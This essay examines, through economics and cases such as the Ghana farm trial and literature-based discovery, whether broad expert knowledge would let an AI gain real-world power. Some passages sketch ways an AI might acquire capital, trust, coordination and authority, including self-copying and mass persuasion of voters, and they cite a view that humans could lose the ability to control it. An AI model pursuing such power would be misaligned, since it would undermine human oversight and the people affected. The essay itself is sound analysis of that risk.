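# Is knowledge the binding constraint on real-world power?

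## The argument and its premises

Language models learn from much of what people have written, across every field. Some people argue that an AI with expert knowledge of everything would still gain little power from it, because power depends mainly on capital, physical action, trust, legitimacy and coordination. Others reply that broad knowledge is a means of getting all of these. In economists' terms, they disagree about which constraint on power is binding, meaning that loosening it would increase power while loosening the others would do little.

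The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made the sceptical case in a short essay on 16 May, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner pointed out that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He then tried a narrower definition, skill with abstract concepts, and noticed that the most powerful people do not have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. He argues that power comes from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and that government gives him a great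 deal of authority.

A reader replied to Patel in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, agreeing that physicists don't run the world but adding that "we've never had a human physicist who also read all the other books". The one-sentence reply does not explain how reading the other books would give anyone authority. Still, Patel's observation is direct evidence only about people who know one subject very well, not about someone who knows every subject that well, since no such person has lived. A sceptic could answer that encyclopaedists don't run the world either, but their knowledge is broad and thin, and the reader had in mind a physicist's depth in every subject.

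In October 2025, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a related claim about economic growth in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. He writes that insufficient intelligence is not the binding constraint on growth today, and that human beings together already have more cognitive ability than ever before. He gives three reasons. First, growth uses up land, water and energy, and at 10 percent a year the large economies would soon run out of them. Second, new products come from a long cycle of trial, failure and modification, which he thinks no amount of superintelligence could replace with simulation. Third, political interests block many improvements that everybody knows how to make. He suspects that Silicon Valley overestimates what intelligence can achieve because it has spent two decades on software, which scales without anyone having to build untested devices.

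The argument over whether knowledge brings power is much older than computers. When Francis Bacon wrote in 1597 that knowledge itself is power (*ipsa scientia potestas est*), he was writing about God, though people tend to quote him as if he had promised influence to anyone who studies. He was attacking those who held that God foresees more than he brings about, and he separated the part of God's power by which he knows from the part by which he moves and acts. In the *Novum Organum* (1620) he linked human knowledge and human power for a plainer reason: "where the cause is not known the effect cannot be produced". That makes knowledge necessary for power but not sufficient, and Fukuyama could agree to it, as could Thomas Hobbes, who counted the sciences among the small powers. The complaint that the learned are poor and ignored is older still. Thales's neighbours are supposed to have made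 it about him, and in *Ecclesiastes* 9:15–16 (ESV) a poor wise man saves his city by his wisdom and is then forgotten. The writer still ranks wisdom above might, but grants that people despise the poor man's wisdom and do not listen to his words.

### The terms

*Recorded knowledge* is whatever people have written down or otherwise stored, such as the melting point of tungsten or the text of a tax code. A reader can learn it from the record alone. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people cannot fully put into words, such as a potter's ability to feel that the wall of a bowl is about to collapse. People usually pass it on by practice. *Local knowledge* consists of facts about a particular time, place or person that no general record contains, such as which official in a planning office reads the applications.

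Recorded knowledge is not always accessible. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* discusses which parts of AI research machines might take over, and gives the example of a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Acquiring it means persuading its owner, and the article says it may be some time before an AI can handle that negotiation.

*Expert breadth* is expert-level knowledge of many fields in one system. A theoretical physicist commenting on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, gives a small example. The physicist asks a model whether a concept exists in other disciplines, and the model lists several fields that have the same idea under different names. Each of those fields has human experts, but the physicist would have to know which fields to ask before consulting them.

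*Intelligence* is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems, as distinct from the knowledge someone already has. Two people who have never seen a particular video game know equally little about it, and the one who masters it sooner shows more intelligence. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, from Notes from the Circus, discusses the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, who makes a similar distinction. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", because training and prior knowledge can mask how well a system generalises.

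*Power* is the ability to bring about intended effects in the world, even when others resist. A mayor who gets a tram line built over shopkeepers' objections has more power than an engineer who could have designed a better line but was not consulted.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability and influence. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam describes a fast takeoff, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor sooner than the last one did, and capabilities reach superintelligence in a year, months or even days. He doubts this will happen. Ability and influence need not grow at the same rate, so an AI could surpass every human expert and still control no factories several months later.

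### Why a claim about intelligence is not yet a claim about knowledge

Patel and Fukuyama both write about intelligence, and their evidence needs some adjusting before it bears on knowledge.

Patel's evidence is that the people at the top are not the cleverest. Another reader objected that this shows less than it seems to, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The objection is sound, because when an outcome depends on several traits, the person with the most extreme outcome will rarely have the most of any one trait, even an important one. Patel also guesses, without data, that extreme power might correlate less with abstract reasoning than with height. But he also observes that although Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire. If so, technical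 ability did produce a great deal of power, but that power went to a society that already had capital, ships and a government, and little of it reached the inventor.

Fukuyama's thesis is about intelligence, but one of his main examples is about knowledge. Poor countries fail to build city water systems even though engineers already know what a good one looks like. He treats intelligence and knowledge as one resource. This does little harm when discussing humans, because mastering a field takes years, the people who master difficult fields are mostly clever, and hardly anyone has time to master more than two or three. When such a person succeeds or fails, nobody can say how much of the result is due to knowledge and how much to intelligence.

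Training on the written record gave language models an enormous stock of knowledge before they could reason well with it. Two years ago, Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why the models could not use their knowledge of so many fields to connect ideas and make new discoveries. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI systems were doing this in mathematics and had produced hundreds of important results, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes these results to great persistence together with a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from adjacent domains.

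The episode shows that a large stock of knowledge can go almost unused until the ability to use it arrives. The models of 2024 had broad expert knowledge but little influence. This does not show that such knowledge is worth little, because the models may have reasoned too poorly to use it. But a mathematician needs no factory, permit or voters to prove a theorem. Mathematics is close to the only field where the inputs that Patel and Fukuyama call scarce hardly matter, so success there does not refute their claim about the rest of the world. Patel remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor.

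### The five steps

Restated for knowledge, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Large effects in the world need several inputs together: knowledge, capital, physical action, trust, legitimacy and coordination.
2. These inputs replace one another poorly.
3. Knowledge is, or soon will be, the abundant one.
4. Knowing more does not quickly obtain the scarce ones.
5. So more knowledge adds little power, and power grows at the speed of the scarce inputs.

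Step 2 concerns whether knowledge can replace a missing input, while step 4 concerns whether knowledge can obtain one. A company with brilliant chemists and no cash cannot pay wages with its knowledge of chemistry, but it may be able to sell a patent and pay them next month. Someone can therefore accept that knowledge never replaces money and still think it is an excellent way to get money. Without step 4, the argument covers only the present, in which more knowledge adds nothing because capital and trust are taken as they are. The argument needs step 4 to extend that conclusion to the future.

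The sceptic's argument also depends on what "quickly" means. Over centuries, people have used knowledge to obtain capital, machines and armies. The argument requires that turning knowledge into these resources be slow compared with the growth of AI ability, and how slow depends on the forecast at issue. A five-year delay would rule out an overnight seizure of power but would do little to reassure anyone planning for the 2030s.

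Fukuyama states step 4 most bluntly. A superintelligent machine may understand the political obstacles to a public project, he writes, "but it will have no way of overcoming them". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) that power is a property of both the AI system and the environment in which people deploy it, and that we control that environment. For Fukuyama, the scarce inputs are out of the machine's reach because of how the world is, whereas Narayanan's point implies that their scarcity is partly a matter of policy, which people could relax through carelessness or for profit.

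### Which step each reply denies

Hardly anyone rejects step 1 outright. The nearest thing to a rejection is a comparison the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used: intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, the fate of gorillas depends on what people do, and machines more intelligent than people could likewise be very powerful relative to them. Notes from the Circus objects that the comparison illustrates helplessness without specifying which capacities would put people in the gorillas' position, or how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who oppose it. The objection is fair, but the comparison is still a problem for the sceptic. Early humans had no capital or institutions that gorillas lacked, so whatever set them apart must have enabled them to obtain those things later. Read this way, Bostrom's comparison counts against step 4, over a very long period,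 but not against step 1.

Several of Patel's readers challenge step 2 on coordination in particular. They point out that people depend on other people because one person can do so little, whereas an AI can copy itself and give the copies the work. One concludes that a superintelligence would need no humans at all. If copies share their goals and memories, they could replace much of the need for trust inside an organisation. They would not obviously remove the need for trust from outsiders, such as a bank or an electorate, who would know the copies no better than the original.

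Someone who thinks that most valuable skill comes only with practice will deny step 3. On that view, a model has abundant recorded knowledge but too little tacit and local knowledge, so the knowledge that matters most is still scarce. Someone who holds this view agrees with the sceptic that power will grow slowly, but thinks this is partly because knowledge is missing. Patel has described how the shortage might end. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, he repeats an earlier suggestion that AI systems could learn while doing different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learn across all their copies, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world.

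Most of the replies dispute step 4, including the reader's remark about the physicist. The remark matters because the scarce inputs are themselves subjects with experts and literatures, including books on raising money, winning elections and running factories. A longer comment under the repost of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum develops the point. The commenter writes that a great physicist may be an idiot about social matters, and a politician with authority may have little sense of what physics and technology could do with the labour he commands. An AI could in principle have both kinds of understanding, and run in thousands of cooperating copies. This is the best reason for thinking that breadth differs in kind from a collection of specialisms, since no specialist sees the opportunities that come from combining them. It leaves open whether understanding how people acquire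 authority gets anyone to grant it, since political scientists have long studied the matter and seldom hold office.

Other replies to step 4 take the scarce inputs one at a time. One of Patel's readers imagines an election in which only one candidate can speak individually to every voter. A second reader answers that this kind of reach scales faster than accountability, since nobody can yet verify which person approved an AI agent's actions. Noah Smith addresses physical action in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, and thinks that even robotics looks conquerable with the current type of AI. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a member of OpenAI's board, gives the starkest denial. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he explains why even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have capabilities that would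 leave humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. If he is right, starting without money, trust or any means of physical action would not hold such a system back for long.

An AI could also get around step 4 without persuading anyone, because the people who hold the scarce inputs may hand them over by choice. One reader notes that the institutions that make AI systems smarter also deploy them in the economy, research, defence and government, so a capable model, unlike a brilliant inventor with no money, starts out attached to wealth and authority. Patel predicts something similar. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", with no single AI outthinking the world. A firm already has a bank account, staff, premises and the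 legal standing to sign contracts, and its owners have good reason to let a system that knows more than they do decide how to use them.

People who accept the premises still read the conclusion in very different ways. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that he expects AI's effects, good and bad, to unfold over decades, not months or years, because so many bottlenecks lie between rising capability and those effects. Early in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. That forecast is consistent with his May essay if influence lags behind ability. How long the lag lasts depends on how fast an AI, or the people who own it, can use what it knows to get what it lacks.

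## What it means for a constraint to bind

If large effects require several inputs that are poor substitutes for one another, whether more knowledge brings more power depends on which input is scarce. Economists have a precise method for identifying the scarce input.

A hypothetical tractor repair shop has 40 hours of mechanics' labour and 12 sets of spare parts each week. Each repair takes two hours of labour and one set of parts, so the mechanics repair 12 tractors and are idle for the remaining 16 hours. One more set of parts would let them repair one more tractor, but one more hour of labour would only add to their idle time. The *shadow price* of an input is how much the outcome improves with one more unit of it. Here the shadow price of parts is one tractor and that of labour is zero, so parts are the binding constraint. If the shop had more than 20 sets, labour would be the binding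 constraint instead. Another set of parts would go unused, and an extra hour of labour would be worth half a tractor.

People who argue about knowledge and power often confuse three claims: that knowledge isn't binding, that it isn't necessary, and that it's useless. With 12 sets of parts, the mechanics' time isn't binding. It is still necessary, because without mechanics nobody mends any tractors, and it is still useful, because it becomes the limit as soon as a big delivery of parts arrives. Fukuyama claims only that intelligence isn't binding on growth today. Patel's remark that physicists don't run the world suggests at most that more physics does little for someone who has no authority, not that knowledge is useless for gaining power.

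### Reading the constraint from prices

Development economists have turned this idea into a method for advising governments. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) observe that reforms that work very well in one country do little in another. A poor country may have dozens of distortions in its economy, and no government can fix them all at once. For each distortion they define a multiplier, λ, as the welfare gain from reducing it slightly, leaving aside any effect on the other distortions. A constraint that doesn't bind has a λ of zero. Leaving out these side effects is a simplification, since fixing one problem can make another worse, and they admit that most of these interactions are very hard to predict. They therefore advise governments to target the distortions with the largest λ, where the direct gain is big enough that side effects are unlikely to cancel it.

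λ can't be observed directly, so economists infer it from what people are willing to pay. If savings are scarce, borrowers should bid up interest rates. This happened in Brazil, where the real overnight rate passed 30 percent in 1998 and foreign debt had reached 460 percent of exports. Brazil didn't have enough savings to fund all its investment ideas. El Salvador also saved and invested little, but its lending rates were the lowest of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had more cash than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment didn't rise, so the shadow price of extra savings there was close to zero.

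Hausmann and colleagues looked for the binding constraint on El Salvador and concluded that the country lacked productive ideas, which are a kind of knowledge. It had lost its cotton industry, its coffee growers were in crisis, and little had replaced them. By productive ideas they mean knowing which products already made elsewhere a Salvadoran firm could make at a profit, rather than research. Their example is the discovery that coffee, an Ethiopian plant, would grow in the hills of Central America. A general record is unlikely to contain the next such answer, because someone has to find it by trying things locally, and whoever tries bears the cost while the neighbours copy the result for nothing.

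The same test works for education. Brazil and El Salvador both had little schooling, but the return to an extra year of it was among the highest in Latin America in Brazil and below the regional average in El Salvador. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani compare Ghana with Thailand. Thailand took until 2005 to reach the level of schooling that Ghana had in 2000, yet incomes boomed in Thailand and stagnated in Ghana. This is weaker evidence than it seems that knowledge wasn't what held Ghana back, because a country may add a lot of schooling without adding much knowledge. Santos and Hani also report a survey of ten developing countries, in six of which at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school couldn't read a few sentences unaided.

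Some people who use the method also criticize it. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, complains that it seldom yields priorities in practice, because almost every problem turns out to be a major constraint in some context. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, concedes that nobody can be sure of having found the right constraint. He still thinks the method is useful, because anyone who recommends a remedy presumes some constraint, and others can ask for the evidence.

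We can ask the AI sceptic for the same thing. If trust is scarce and expertise abundant, people should be paying a lot for trust and less and less for expert advice. Rodrik adds an indirect test. When a constraint binds, activities that depend heavily on the scarce input should do worse than activities that hardly use it. By this test, AI's success in mathematics, where the scarce inputs hardly matter, supports the sceptic, but only weakly, because a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually easy to train on.

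### How easily one input replaces another

Labour and parts in the tractor shop can't replace each other at all. Most inputs can, up to a point, since a careful mechanic can coax another season out of a worn bearing. Economists describe the degree of replacement with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. Let K be knowledge, and let C be everything that the sceptic calls scarce, lumped together and held at 1:

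Y = [½K^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the output, here the power to bring about intended effects. The substitution parameter, ρ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements and the scarce one caps the output. If ρ is very negative, the formula behaves like the tractor shop. Above zero, the inputs are substitutes and there is no cap, and at ρ = 1 a unit of knowledge is as good as a unit of anything else.

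At ρ = −1 the formula simplifies to 2K/(K + 1). One unit of knowledge gives an output of 1, ten units give 20/11, or about 1.82, and a hundred give about 1.98. Output approaches 2 as knowledge grows without limit. At K = 100, doubling knowledge would raise output by about half a percent, while doubling C would raise it by about 98 percent. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred units of knowledge give (½ × 10 + ½)², or about 30, and output has no upper limit as knowledge grows.

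| Knowledge (K) | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.67 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.8 | 1,024 | no limit |

Step 2 of the sceptical argument therefore depends heavily on how poorly the inputs replace one another. At ρ = −0.1, knowledge and the other inputs are still complements, so there is a ceiling, but it is a thousand times the starting point, which is too high to reassure anyone.

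The formula also shows why the claim that power requires knowledge should be kept separate from the claim that more knowledge adds power. When ρ is below zero, output falls to zero if K is zero, so knowledge is necessary, but adding more of it soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.5, someone with no knowledge still gets a quarter of the original output, and more knowledge keeps raising output without limit. A sceptic who says both that power doesn't require knowledge and that extra knowledge quickly stops adding power is relying on two different values of ρ.

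### Kording and Marinescu's model

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a function of this kind to the whole economy. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, wanted to explain why AI researchers expect explosive growth while most economists don't. They divide production into an intelligence sector, for work a person or machine could do remotely, and a physical sector, for work that needs a body on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Each sector has its own labour and capital, and workers can move between the two. AI capital can grow very fast, but the physical sector can't.

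The reasoning comes from the study of movement. An arm or an excavator changes the world, and intelligence makes the change less wasteful. Once no waste is left, more intelligence cannot improve the result. Kording's example in *Intelligence saturation* is a baseball batter who could not reach every ball even with an infinitely clever brain, because his arm can move only so fast. In the model, output levels off as intelligence grows if the physical sector stays the same size and ρ is below zero.

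Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured ρ directly for these two sectors. They use a figure from research on American manufacturing, which puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (another way of expressing ρ) at about 0.6, corresponding to a ρ of −0.67. They justify this by likening capital to the physical input and labour to intelligence. The match is rough because many factory workers do manual work, so the figure partly reflects how well machines replace manual labour rather than intelligence. They also try values from −1.0 to −0.1, and output has a ceiling in every run because all of these values are negative. In a separate simulation they set ρ to 0.25, and the ceiling disappears.

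Even if the borrowed figure is right, the ceiling may be high enough for the world to be transformed before output reaches it. The ceiling equals the physical sector's output multiplied by τ^(1/ρ), where τ is that sector's weight in the economy. Kording and Marinescu set τ at 0.2 to illustrate a possible path for wages; they did not estimate it. With that value, an economy that began with one unit of each input would level off at about 11 times its original output. If ρ were −1.0, it would level off at 5 times, and if ρ were −0.1, at nearly ten million times.

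The ceiling also rises in proportion to the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu note that capital input in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. If AI became limitless and the physical sector kept growing at about that rate, the economy would eventually grow at that rate too. This is a calculable version of the sceptic's conclusion that power grows at the rate of the scarce inputs. The economist Benjamin Jones has built a similar model of research, in which the tasks that AI can't speed up hold back the rest.

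Kording and Marinescu offer four kinds of evidence for saturation:

- Intelligence predicts earnings, but among the top 3 percent of earners cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise. A famous study of gifted American children turned away two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low.
- The number of researchers keeps rising while research productivity falls by 8 to 10 percent a year.
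- Computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak, far less than the pace of improvement in chips might have suggested.
- Chatbots saved Danish workers who used them about 3 percent of their time. In an American survey from 2024 the saving came to 1.4 percent across the whole workforce.

Nearly all of this is evidence of diminishing returns, which don't imply a ceiling. Returns also diminish at ρ = 0.5, where an extra unit of knowledge adds 0.5 to output when K is 1 and only about 0.28 when K is 100, yet output grows without limit as K rises. The four findings can't show whether the gains are approaching zero or only shrinking, so they can't distinguish the two cases. The evidence about gifted children also concerns IQ rather than knowledge. The American survey measured what people did with the chatbots of 2024, which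 were far less capable than today's.

One of Kording's readers raised a different worry, that if robots are held back mainly by their control software rather than their motors and joints, better AI would quickly enlarge the physical sector too. The formula doesn't rule this out. A ceiling set by the physical sector constrains AI only while AI can't do much to enlarge that sector.

### Finding the constraint by experiment

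Loosening one constraint at a time for randomly chosen people, and seeing what they do, gives more direct evidence than borrowed parameters and interest rates. Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014) did this with maize farmers in northern Ghana in *Agricultural Decisions After Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*. Trials on local plots had shown that spending another $60 an acre on fertiliser and the labour to apply it produced $215 more output, but the median farmer used no chemicals. When asked why they didn't invest more, farmers most often said that they lacked capital, and they also mentioned the risk of bad rainfall.

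These explanations lead to different predictions. If farmers are short of money, a cash grant should raise their spending on the farm. Free insurance should lower it a little, because it gives them no money now and less reason to provide for the future. If the problem is risk, insurance should raise spending and cash should make little difference.

In the first year the economists randomly assigned 502 households to four groups. The cash grants were $85 an acre, or about $420 per farmer. The insurance had an expected value of $47 an acre and paid out when local rain gauges recorded too many dry or wet days. In the second year they added more households, gave some of them cash, and sold insurance at randomly chosen prices. The effects below combine data from both years.

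| Group | Households in year 1 | Effect on total farm spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only | 117 | +$2 (standard error $149) |
| Insurance only | 135 | +$266 (standard error $134) |
| Cash and insurance | 95 | +$338 (p = 0.02) |
| Neither | 155 | average spending $2,058 |

Insured farmers spent about 13 percent more and cultivated about one extra acre, on top of an average of six. They chose how much land to plant before any payout could arrive, so they weren't simply spending the insurance money. Karlan and colleagues conclude that uninsured risk was the binding constraint on farmers' investment.

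The cash result alone is weaker evidence against a shortage of money than it looks. Its standard error is $149, so the true effect of cash on total spending could have been nearly $300, which is larger than the estimate for insurance. The farmers who received only insurance are better evidence, because they put in an extra $266 worth of labour and materials, which they could not have done without some way of raising it. The farmers therefore seem to have been mostly wrong about what was holding them back, which is a reason for caution about any constraint identified by asking people or by looking at who succeeds.

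Cash still helped families in other ways. Those who received only cash held about $600 more in livestock and grain after the harvest than the control group, and they were 8 percentage points less likely to report having missed meals for lack of money. The shadow price of cash was near zero for total farm spending but substantial for eating. Insurance raised spending, but the economists could not detect an increase in profits, partly because the value of a family's own labour is hard to estimate. A constraint always binds on a particular outcome. Knowledge might likewise do a lot for an AI company's revenue and very little for its authority over anyone, though both count as "power".

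A trial of this design could directly test whether knowledge is the binding constraint by offering expert advice in place of insurance. Karlan and Udry, who also worked on the farm trial, ran one in Ghana that gave tailors cash grants, business advice, both or neither.

### When the constraint moves

A shadow price measures the value of one more unit of an input under present conditions, so it can go out of date. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for a decade after modest reforms. Tourism and export factories could flourish despite the country's weak institutions because they operated in enclaves with private security and special customs rules. But growth made the banks larger and more powerful than the regulator could handle, and when a banking crisis came, the state took on losses worth more than 20 percent of GDP. Hausmann and colleagues interpret this as a rise in the shadow price of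 good institutions as other obstacles fell away.

Knowledge could likewise start or stop being the binding constraint. If investors and governments keep supplying AI developers with money, machines and official backing, those inputs may stop being scarce, and gaps in the systems' knowledge would start to bind. So even if knowledge isn't the binding constraint on power in 2026, it could be by 2030.

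A deeper objection denies that knowledge belongs in the formula as one more ingredient. Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, reviews the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, in which the search for new ideas drives growth. In Econlib's *Definitions and Basics*, Romer compares the economy to a kitchen. Ingredients are limited, so people who only cooked more of the same dishes would eventually run out. Growth comes from better recipes. *Growth and Ideas* describes Romer's division of goods into objects and ideas, where an idea is a set of instructions that can be stored as a string of bits. Any number of people can follow the same instructions at once, but only one of them can use a given oven. Romer adds in *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth* that incomprehensibly many discoveries remain to be found.

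Suppose someone gives the tractor shop a manual on reconditioning worn parts. The manual adds no new parts or labour, but if reconditioning a set takes two hours, the mechanics can use their 16 idle hours to mend four more tractors. Anyone who had seen the idle mechanics and concluded that only new parts could help would have been wrong, because that was true only of the old way of doing repairs.

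In the production function, a recipe like this multiplies C by a factor B, because the same parts, money and machines produce more. At ρ = −1, the ceiling becomes 2B instead of 2. Suppose, for illustration, that B doubles with every tenfold increase in knowledge. Then ten units of knowledge give an output of 3.3 and a hundred give 7.7, compared with 1.82 and 1.98 before. Output no longer has a ceiling, although the inputs are still equally poor substitutes for each other. So the sceptic's conclusion can be false even if step 2 is true.

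Kording and Marinescu include a productivity factor for the physical sector in their equations, which could represent better recipes, but they hold it at 1 in all their simulations. Innovation enters their model only through the amount of AI capital and the share of intelligence tasks that AI takes over. Their result therefore assumes that knowledge never raises the limit of what a given stock of machines and workers can do. They could reply that a batter's arm has a limit, and that a better arm is a new object that someone has to build, which takes capital and time. That seems right for many recipes, though not for the repair manual, which needs only the tools and people already in the shop.

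The harder problem for Romer's side is that people often have a good recipe and don't use it. Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth* contrasts China between 1975 and 2000 with India between 1950 and 1975. China caught up quickly, partly by letting firms bring in ideas already in use abroad, while India fell further behind the United States. Foreign ideas existed in India's case too, so a worldwide shortage of recipes can't explain the difference. Santos and Hani make a similar point about Romer's theory, which implies that poor countries can import knowledge as blueprints and then need only accumulate capital and skills. But by the early 2000s, incomes in most developing regions outside East and South Asia were falling further behind those of rich countries.

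Fertiliser use in northern Ghana shows the same problem on a small scale. The recipe was on record and had worked on farmers' own plots. Farmers with insurance spent $38 more on chemicals than those without it, even though the insurance came with no technical farming advice.

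## Which knowledge is abundant and which is still scarce

Step 3 of the sceptical argument is that knowledge is, or soon will be, the abundant input, as the fertiliser recipe was in Ghana. This was partly true of recorded knowledge long before AI, at least for anyone near a good library. But a book is useful only when somebody reads it, and nobody can read more than a small fraction of a library in a lifetime.

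### What expert breadth adds to a library

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that growing knowledge places a "burden of knowledge" on inventors. Every inventor is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate, and an engineer's training can't be handed over in an afternoon the way a lathe can. So as the stock of knowledge grows, each generation has to study for longer or master a smaller share of the whole.

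He looked for it in American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Among people who invented alone, the chance of switching fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6 percent a decade. Teams were bigger and lone inventors switched fields less often where patents built on a larger body of earlier patents. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field, which suggests that people in the harder fields cope by narrowing what they learn rather than by studying for longer. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor, but they needed Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person in the world who knew how to turn it into a working chip.

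In Jones's model, an inventor who masters a share b of a field of depth D has an educational cost of (bD)^ε, where ε is above zero, and has ideas at a rate proportional to b^β. If the field becomes twice as deep and inventors study as much as before, b halves. Each inventor would then have half as many ideas if β = 1, but only about 7 percent fewer if β = 0.1. Jones assumes β is above zero because someone who knows more facts and methods can combine them in more ways, but his patent data don't measure β.

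A language model learns once, in training, and every copy then has the whole of b. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where having only one lifetime to specialise limits a person but does not obviously limit a machine. The value of this advantage depends on β, which reflects how many good ideas need knowledge from widely separated areas.

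Teams can solve this problem, as Intel's did, but Hoff and Mazor knew what they were missing. Another team may be like the physicist on Noahpinion, who wouldn't have known which kinds of experts to ask.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in the 1980s that published papers can together imply discoveries nobody has made, which he called undiscovered public knowledge. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that the pieces are all in print but lie in fields whose researchers don't know of one another. If one group of papers connects A with B and another connects B with C, a link between A and C may go unnoticed because no one has read both.

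His best-known case is Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers go into spasm. According to *EpiphaNet*, he searched the papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. He then searched the literature on these blood factors for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. This suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, an idea that by his account no one had proposed before. He published it in 1986, though he was not a physician.

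In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested the treatment on 32 patients, who took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's (the form with no underlying disease) who had an attack in the first test, five of 11 on fish oil had none in a later test, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness didn't benefit. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson took the trial as support for his method. That seems fair, though the trial was small and the treatment worked for only one form of the condition.

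A machine that had read everything would produce many candidates for such discoveries, but finding the real ones would still take judgment and experiments. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program listed everything linked to Raynaud's through shared intermediate terms and ranked the results by the number of links. Fish oil came 1,025th. Testing the 1,024 candidates above it one after another, in 17-week trials like the Albany one, would take more than 300 years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that most paths through a large network of concepts mean nothing scientifically, and that only experiments can establish which of the plausible ones are right. Swanson had read two literatures and had also judged which of many possible links made medical sense.

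### Results from joining distant fields

In May 2026 an AI system connected two fields in a way that specialists had missed for 80 years. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make it grow substantially faster than that. OpenAI (2026) reported that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The model built these arrangements with tools from algebraic number theory that number theorists knew well but nobody had expected to matter for distances on a plane.

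Disproving the unit distance conjecture took broad knowledge, but that knowledge would not have been enough without unusual patience. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians, discusses how people had missed the answer. Bloom lists four things a human would have needed, of which only the last is knowledge: to spend a long time on the problem, to try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, to think it worth carrying his construction over to other number systems, and to know the relevant part of number theory. Gowers credits both the model's encyclopaedic knowledge and its freedom from worries about time. Sawin adds that the most natural way of generalising the grid only gives Erdős's old bound again, whichever number system one chooses, so a number theorist who tried it would have had good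 reason to stop.

Daniel Litt suggests that incentives to specialise may have kept mathematicians from finding some good results. If he is right, β is not tiny, at least in mathematics. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) cites supporting research from other sciences, which found that outsiders from distant disciplines are especially likely to introduce the combinations that prove surprising and influential. However, that research covers combinations that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many outsiders wasted their time.

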